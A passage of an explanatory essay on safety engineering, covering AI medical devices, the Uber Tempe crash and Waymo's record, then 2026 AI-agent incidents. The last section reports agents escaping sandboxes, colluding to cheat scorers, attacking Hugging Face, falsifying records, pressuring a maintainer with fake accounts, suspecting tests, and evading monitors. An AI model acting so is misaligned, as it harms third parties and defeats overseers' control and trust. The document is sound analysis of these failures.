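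Such a plan for an eye-screening device might cover a second camera. The manufacturer could commit to photographing 200 people with the disease and 200 without it, having experts grade the pictures, and releasing the update only if the 95 percent interval for sensitivity lies entirely above 80 percent. The FDA would agree to the test before anyone knew the result, as with the targets in the original trial.

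Such a plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. A frozen model can also become less accurate because a clinic hires new staff or a hospital begins to admit more cancer patients. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for continuous monitoring after release.

Such monitoring is difficult because a missed diagnosis is usually not apparent right away. At the rates in the IDx-DR trial, specialists would have to examine about 23 people with negative results to find one missed case. Sepsis alarms are also hard to monitor because a correct alert may look false in the records if doctors respond early enough to prevent sepsis.

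Incident reports help, but they depend on how manufacturers classify events. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model reclassify 1,841 reports about AI devices. When the model and the manufacturer disagreed about an event's severity, human reviewers who had a preference usually agreed with the model. One manufacturer had classified a patient's death during an MRI scan as an injury.

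### How widely manufacturers test

Li and colleagues also used the language model to analyse the public summaries of more than 1,200 AI devices that the FDA authorised by mid-2025. The share that mention testing at more than one site rose over the years from 20 percent to over 50 percent. The share that describe a prospective test, which follows new patients instead of using old records, stayed near 10 percent. Manufacturers may have run tests that the summaries leave out, so the rise could partly reflect better reporting.

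Windecker and colleagues reviewed the FDA's entries for 903 AI devices. Of these entries, 56 percent listed a clinical study, 24 percent stated that there had been none, and the rest had no information on this. The FDA had cleared 97 percent of the devices as substantially equivalent to an existing product, the same route that the Therac-25 took. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. The entries listed a clinical study for 30 percent of the recalled devices and 57 percent of the others. This is weak evidence that studies prevent recalls, because two thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the others, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

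Few manufacturers have tested whether their AI devices improve patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025. Three devices had been studied for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

Hospitals can fill part of this gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the Epic model on its own patients, and a large health system has enough patients to do so. But a primary care office that screens five people with diabetes a week would need more than three years to see as many cases of retinopathy as there were in the IDx-DR trial, even if the disease were equally common among its patients.

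## Automated driving: the Tempe crash and the evidence since

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, nothing in it had broken, and its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The developer of an automated car cannot control who steps into the road, whereas a clinic can restrict an eye-screening device to one camera and one group of patients.

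### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radars, cameras, a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and its own driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, and the woman came from the left, at a place without a crosswalk. This timeline is from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

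| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
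| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, the goal was usually to follow that lane. But whenever the object's class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. If an object moves 5 feet to the right in one second, a program can use the two positions to predict that it will move another 10 feet in the next two seconds. With only the second position, the program can't calculate the object's direction.

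The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. It also did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second pause for the software to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, as it did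 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The pause used up most of the remaining time, but removing it would not have saved her. Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its permitted maximum. The software had already lost the time it needed while its classification kept changing.

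The operator was the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash.

### A hazard known to the trainers

Uber's designers had made no provision in the software for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although others inside the company knew of the hazard. Trainers used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way. Uber's test division had no formal safety plan and no safety department responsible for making sure that the software's design addressed hazards known to trainers and operators.

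A HAZOP of the tracking function could have exposed the other flaw. Applying the guide word "other than" to "the software assigns a class" gives the deviation "the class changes while the object is moving". The consequence is that the software loses the object's direction. Classifiers normally change their output sometimes, so the deviation was bound to occur.

Uber had also removed two safeguards. The first was the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because its radars could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. In a simulation by Volvo, which assumed perfect sensors, a car with this braking switched on avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. When a British research centre recreated the situation on a test track,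 a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. The second safeguard was a second operator in the car, whom Uber had removed about five months before the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk management as a contributing cause. That ranking is debatable, because the NTSB also wrote in its report that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had evidence of this too, having caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018, even though supervisors seldom looked at the videos from inside the cars. Uber's design depended on the operator reacting quickly, as Boeing's had depended on pilots, and nobody had shown that such a quick reaction was likely.

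Test driving had given little warning of the crash, though Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, even 50,000 trips with unchanged software and no such crash would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such crashes was below about one in 17,000 trips.

### Standards for accidents without a failure

ISO 26262, the older standard for road vehicles, deals with faults such as a short circuit or a programming error that makes a brake controller misbehave. But the Tempe car recorded no sensor or system failure on that trip. Radar and lidar detected the woman, the tracking software discarded her earlier positions as designed, and the pause lasted exactly one second. The Mars Polar Lander was similarly lost even though every part met its requirements.

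ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers what it calls the safety of the intended functionality. It addresses functional insufficiency, in which a system behaves unsafely although nothing has broken, because its design does not cover the situation. The insufficiency can be in the specification, such as the missing provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, or in performance, such as a classifier that cannot recognise a person behind a bicycle. Work on the standard began before the Tempe crash, but the crash closely matches the kind of failure it addresses.

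The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. With examples from Tempe, some of them invented:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian uses a crosswalk and the car stops | A pedestrian crosses elsewhere and the software does not expect it |
| Unknown | An untested kind of vehicle appears and the car happens to avoid it | A person with a bicycle keeps changing class, and each change erases the earlier positions |

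The last entry assumes that nobody at Uber had foreseen this combination. Engineers deal with a known unsafe scenario by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving, and deal with those they find in the same way. They aim to shrink the unknown unsafe area until the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can list the scenarios in that area, so the developer has to argue that it is small.

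UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, sets out how to make such an argument for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. The developer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor examines it. The standard sets no pass mark or number of test miles. The National Academies describe the safety case as a detailed set of arguments that changes with the product and covers design decisions, risk assessments and testing. The standard also calls for measurements in service that would reveal a false claim.

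A safety case for the Tempe tests would have needed to claim that the operator watches the road and takes over in time. Uber's camera facing the operator could have provided the evidence. On the crash trip, it showed her looking down 34 percent of the time the car was moving. An assessor who saw a sample of such videos would have rejected the claim, or at least asked why there was no longer a second operator. But a safety case helps only if its readers see the unfavourable evidence, and the FAA often did not see it for the 737 MAX.

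### Novelty inside the design domain

Uber had restricted its software to an operational design domain of mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and no heavy rain or snow, and the crash happened within those limits. The National Academies call a street an open world, where new kinds of objects and behaviour turn up even when the system is inside its domain. Restricting a car to mapped routes can keep it off motorways but doesn't prevent it from meeting a new type of scooter.

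They conclude that such a system must detect novelty and respond with caution. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and approach until it can. If the object is unfamiliar and might move, the car should leave it a very large margin. Uber's software instead treated unknown objects as stationary.

Detecting novelty is itself unreliable. A detector compares the network's internal representation of an object with its representations of familiar ones, but the network learns only the features its training task requires. Suppose it can tell buses from trucks because buses have a row of side windows. A truck with loose pipes sliding off the back has no such windows, so its representation may be the same as any other truck's, and the detector would not flag it.

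Engineers can test a detector by leaving some kinds of object out of its training data. They might train it on 20 kinds of vehicle, then show it five others and count how many it flags. The result applies to unfamiliar objects it meets later only if those five are representative of them. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this before the system is in use.

The Good–Turing estimate is a partial answer. It estimates the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose test cars log a million encounters, and 40 kinds of object appear only once. The chance that the next encounter brings something new is then about 40 in a million. At that rate, 4,000 cars with 500 encounters each per day would meet about 80 unfamiliar objects a day. The estimate assumes that the streets stay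 the same and that somebody notices each new kind, and it counts harmless new objects as well as dangerous ones.

### The arithmetic of test miles

If nobody can list the dangers, developers might simply drive until the record is convincing. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how long this would take. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that automated cars are no worse takes

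```
3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) = about 275 million miles without a death
```

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance, assuming no one dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Showing that the cars are moderately safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, takes billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

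Less severe outcomes are more frequent than deaths, so comparing their rates takes far fewer miles of driving. Crash comparisons therefore usually begin with injuries, although a system could in principle prevent many small collisions and still cause rare fatal ones.

### What 271 million miles have established

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. The total had grown by 50 million miles in three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so the fleet must have passed RAND's 275 million soon afterwards. This does not settle RAND's question, because the 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies and the system stays the same, whereas Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and has kept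 updating its software. Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The record is much more informative about other outcomes. The table gives approximate numbers of crashes, regardless of who was at fault. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
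|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

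Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police reports in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that drivers fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes, which raises the human total by almost half. Without this correction, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696 and Waymo's advantage from 82 to 74 percent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

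The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The average includes drunk and tired people and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that a comparison with such a fleet mainly shows the value of expensive sensors and automatic emergency braking. The objection is fair if the claim is that the software drives better than a careful person in a new car. It matters less to a pedestrian, who has to cope with the drivers actually on the road. Waymo's human figures are also not adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

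An outside study supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only collisions that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, which left 64. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer with injuries. The crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

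The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. The institute's president said no one could continuously monitor a large expansion with the current data.

### Stopped school buses

A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody does not appear in crash statistics. In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop when a bus on an undivided road flashes its red lights, because children may be about to cross. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

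The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began an inquiry in October 2025. On 5 November Waymo told the Austin district in a letter that it had updated the software, but five of the violations came after that, according to School Bus Fleet. In December the company formally recalled 3,067 cars to update their software.

A later incident, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, so the violation was not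 unique to automated driving. But the Waymo car had stopped correctly, and it drove on because of a wrong answer from the person who was there to resolve the software's doubts.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has since added an incident of 25 March to its investigation. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

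Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many stopped buses the cars met. Suppose the cars used to pass one stopped bus in 1,000 illegally, and the regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is now below one in 10,000. The cars would have to meet about 30,000 stopped buses without a violation, and somebody would have to record any violation that occurred. Simulation can produce that many encounters quickly, but it shows only how the cars respond to simulated buses.

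### The open street and the learned component

One explanation of these difficulties is that streets are open environments, and that established methods will work if engineers supplement them. The Tempe crash gives this view considerable support. Uber's most damaging rules were design decisions that a reviewer could have challenged. The software erased an object's track when its classification changed, did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, and delayed braking for one second. After the crash, Uber changed all three rules through ordinary engineering. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation replayed a case that the engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one. But Volvo's conventional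 emergency braking would probably also have prevented the death or made it much less likely.

The opposing view is that, wherever the car drives, learned perception breaks the link between a requirement and the evidence that the system meets it. Nobody can define "recognise every pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and robustness proofs cover only tiny changes to an image. That leaves testing. The National Academies find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training favours accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones.

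The National Academies propose that developers divide the design domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk, and set an accuracy target for each according to the possible harm. Developers would then collect enough training data to meet every target, and a separate team would gather its own data to test the result. Setting separate targets prevents good performance on empty roads from hiding bad performance near schools, but the method still depends on a complete catalogue.

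The eye-screening device helps to separate the two explanations. It also relies on learned perception, but the FDA could accept a trial of 819 people as evidence because the task was narrow and the agency could tolerate a test that missed about one case in eight. No regulator would accept a car that missed one pedestrian in eight. Engineers cannot list every hazard on an open street, and learned perception makes it hard to show that they have dealt with the hazards they do list. Every developer listed stopped school buses from the start. A programmer can write a rule that the car must not pass a bus with active signals, and even prove that the program obeys it. But as with the infusion pump's air sensor, the proof would show only that the program responds correctly to the reading it receives, which here is a judgement by a trained network or a remote assistant.

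The first view is right that hazard analysis, independent braking and proper supervision would have helped in Tempe, and the novelty of the technology does not excuse a developer who omits them. But the most convincing evidence for Waymo's cars comes from the miles they drove after the company had removed the human driver. Waymo says that its crash record does not establish that the cars are safe enough, and that it makes this judgement before release, in its safety case. The record also does not transfer easily to other conditions or other companies' cars. It includes no motorway driving and hardly any snow, and a rival with different sensors and software would have to collect its own evidence from the start.

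## General-purpose AI agents: the incidents of 2026

A general-purpose AI agent can attempt almost any task that a person can do on a computer, whereas a robotaxi always has the same task, even though it can meet almost anything on a street. The agent's core is a language model that plans the steps, runs programs, browses websites and passes work to other agents, with little or no supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had intended to keep those agents off the internet and apart from one another.

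### The July intrusion

The tests were cybersecurity exercises, some of them impossible to solve. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what three outside investigators, two of them from the research nonprofit METR, found in about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat. An agent that had judged its exercise unsolvable set up the board, and more than 50 others posted on it within a few hours. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make it accept cheated answers.

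The agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. They used an internal service so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI's staff investigated and restricted the service, but did not yet understand the scale of the activity. The company later admitted that early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

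The agents posted messages to each other on an internal service that all their sandboxes could reach. OpenAI had assumed that separate sandboxes would keep the agents separate. In fault-tree terms, the shared service was a common cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. There is about a 70 percent chance that at least one will find it, but on average only about one agent gets out. If the agents can share what they find, all 1,200 can leave once any of them finds a way, which raises the average to about 840.

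Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. More than 7 percent of the records contained deliberately false outputs. However, the ones the investigators saw were obvious trial runs, and the investigators found no sign that the agents had altered the master copies.

### Listing hazards for a system without a fixed task

Engineers had begun adapting hazard analysis to learned components several years earlier. In 2022 Qi and colleagues extended HAZOP to an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object-detection network. An ordinary HAZOP would cover the vehicle's functions. They added a second level for the way people train the network and a third for the layers inside it, as well as new guide words such as "wrong" and "perturbed". These rows are condensed from their tables:

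| Level | Deviation | Cause | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | No data reaches the network | The camera drops out briefly | Erratic path | A second, acoustic guidance system |
| Training | Wrong label | Somebody mislabels a picture | Inaccurate predictions | Checks on the labels |
| Inside the network | Imprecise features | Too few layers | Wrong outputs | A deeper network |

Including the training level improves the analysis, because an analysis of the vehicle alone would trace a wrong output only as far as the network. But the study covers only perception, not the learned software that plans the vehicle's movements. The probabilities that link the levels are illustrative, and the team concedes that experts choose guide words subjectively.

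HAZOP is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent because each row starts from an intention, such as "find the dock", and an agent's intention is roughly "do what the user asks". Combining that with the guide word "other than" gives a list of everything else the agent could do, which no team can work through.

STPA, the search for unsafe control actions, starts from a map of who controls what, so it depends less on a fixed task. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an imagined agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and may not be trustworthy. The map includes the employee who sets the tasks, two AI models that monitor the agent, a human auditor, and the team that can shut it down. Mylius started from 18 hazards and followed one of them, a leak of the company's secret code, to scenarios such as these:

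- The team detects a leak but delays the shutdown, because the research is urgent and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
- The command that erases the agent's memory between tasks fails, and nothing checks whether it worked.
- The agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless.
- The agent hides information in files that it may edit, and finds it again after its memory has been erased.

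An FMEA of the software would probably have found the failed command but not the urgent research or the persuaded auditor.

Another of the 18 hazards was an agent creating unauthorised communication channels. The hidden files also resemble the July message board, except that in July the agents left information for one another. So the central hazard was on a public list about a year before the intrusion. A company that took it seriously might have asked which of its services let one sandbox write something that another could read.

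The analysis would still have missed much of what happened. It covers one working agent, with a second copy of the same model as its monitor, so it does not consider hundreds of agents cooperating. It starts once the agent is in use, but the July agents were still being tested. It also omits sandboxes, which are left for a fuller version. All six losses it lists are the AI company's, although Mylius notes that a full analysis could include other people's. A break-in at Hugging Face would therefore count only through its effects on OpenAI, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation.

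Mylius also took the 18 hazards from an existing threat model, so the exercise does not show that STPA would have produced them. A capable agent tries one route after another past the defences to finish its task, unlike the hazards for which engineers developed these methods, such as an air bubble in a pump. Analysts can list "unauthorised channel" as a hazard without being able to name every channel an agent might use.

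According to Mylius, the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mention workshops and discussions among experts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. Trying one need not take much work. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects. Catching them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Behaviour that nobody has specified

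*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of research priorities for the safety of general-purpose AI, and came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It defines verification as giving "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. A proof like the one for seL4 fits this definition, but so does a reasoned argument without a proof. Both need a specification, and nobody has written one for a general-purpose agent that a proof could use. The Consensus also acknowledges that the science of building trustworthy AI does not yet cover all the risks.

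To prove that an agent will not attack systems outside its assignment, engineers would have to define "attack" and "outside" for every assignment a user might give. For example, logging in to a company's server with a password found online is normally a crime, but it is acceptable if the company has hired the agent's user to test its security, under a contract that the agent may never have seen.

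Clear instructions can serve as a partial specification for a language model, although no proof guarantees that the model will follow them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated security exercises with no real targets. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra went beyond its assignment and completed an attack on a third party's software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of bounds. But Astra had often recognised in its reasoning that limits applied and crossed them anyway, so unclear wording was only part of the problem.

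Formal methods can still establish facts about the software around an agent. Engineers could prove, for example, that a kernel lets two sandboxes exchange data only by permitted routes. That proof would still hold if the agents in July communicated through a shared service that was one of those routes. A proof that no route exists would be stronger, but an agent cut off from everything can do little useful work outside a test.

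### When the system suspects a test

Unlike a pump, an AI agent may behave differently when it is being tested, because its instructions or surroundings may suggest that the situation is artificial. AISI lists this as an important limitation of its own work, because such changes may make its results unreliable. In one test, AISI examined the alignment of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended. In 96 percent of the runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

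A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and one that does believe it may still behave as usual. But the suspicion limits what a good result can show. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 test runs. By the rule of three, it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 percent of runs like these. Now suppose it suspected a test in 960 of them and always behaves well when it suspects one. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean runs show only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 7 percent of such cases. To lower that limit to 0.3 percent, the testers would need 25,000 runs at the same rate of suspicion.

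Using real websites and services makes a security exercise more convincing, but mistakes can then harm real people. In late July 2026 AISI ran 122 security exercises with seven models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to these models. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

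AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

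In the original incident, Mythos 5 noticed evidence that its surroundings were real but discounted it. It wrote in its reasoning that GitHub, the site where it submitted the code, was more likely to be the real site, iTnews reports. But it still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes its test results too favourable. It may also mistake a real target for a fake one and do real damage. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against excusing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nobody could get hurt. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure of alignment.

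Testers can look for suspicion in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI tested whether its models could alter their written reasoning on request. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra managed it in 60.9 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent. Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that somebody was monitoring it. Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, without writing any steps, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

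A monitor can instead check only what a model does. AISI tested this in a simulated sandbox with weak protection, using a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards. When the model attempted an escape, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so at most about 16 percent of runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

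### Safety cases, risk assessments and auditors

OpenAI concluded from the July intrusion that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI has introduced safety cases as part of this process. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape their sandboxes or contact agents in other sandboxes.

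Mylius sketches how a company could build a safety case from an STPA. The top claim is that the system is safe to use in a stated setting. The argument divides this into losses, then into the hazards behind each loss, the control actions that prevent each hazard, the ways in which those actions could go wrong, and finally the evidence for each remedy. Applied to the July tests, one branch might read:

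```
Nobody outside the company comes to harm
  Agents cannot communicate with each other
    No service lets one sandbox write what another can read
      Evidence: a list of all shared services;
                agents that try to exchange messages and fail
```

An outside reviewer could have asked for the list and perhaps noticed the shared service. OpenAI's new containment exercises produce evidence of the second kind. The skill of the models that attempt the exchange limits that evidence, so OpenAI has to repeat the exercises with every stronger model.

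Anthropic publishes risk assessments with a similar structure. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, begins with a threat model and specific pathways to harm, then presents evidence about how the company monitored training, how people use the model, and whether the model has abilities, such as keeping secrets, that would make misbehaviour hard to detect. Readers can dispute individual steps in the argument, but Anthropic chose the threats and gathered the evidence.

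Independent checking is meant to come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 3 December the White House announced dates, which appear in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

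| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors may thus start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Those standards are internal to the companies, whereas an aircraft maker has to meet the FAA's rules.

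OpenAI has named four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

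### Whether layers can make up for missing proof

Developers argue that no layer has to be perfect, because the others can stop or reveal what one misses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandboxes and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weak evidence for the developers' argument, because OpenAI strengthened the system after studying the same case.

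An incident on 20 September was a better test because it was new. A model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Although that layer of protection had failed, the monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than the previous model and tended to exceed its instructions.

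Multiplying the miss rates of layered monitors is valid only if the monitors fail independently, as was also true of the two shutdown systems at Darlington. Suppose that three monitors each miss one dangerous act in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same act only once in 1,000. But if they are similar language models, and one dangerous act in 50 comes with an excuse that gets it past all three, then at least one in 50 gets through, or at least 20 times as many.

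The July investigation suggests this worry is realistic. The investigators had too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found the AI analysis "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected one.

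Other critics accept that layers help but doubt that they are, or will remain, strong enough. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thinks OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be a great improvement if fully carried out, but does not know whether it would be enough. In 2025, before taking part in the July investigation, Greenblatt argued that AI companies were unlikely to produce safety cases offering high assurance, partly because they would struggle to rule out deliberate deception by their models.

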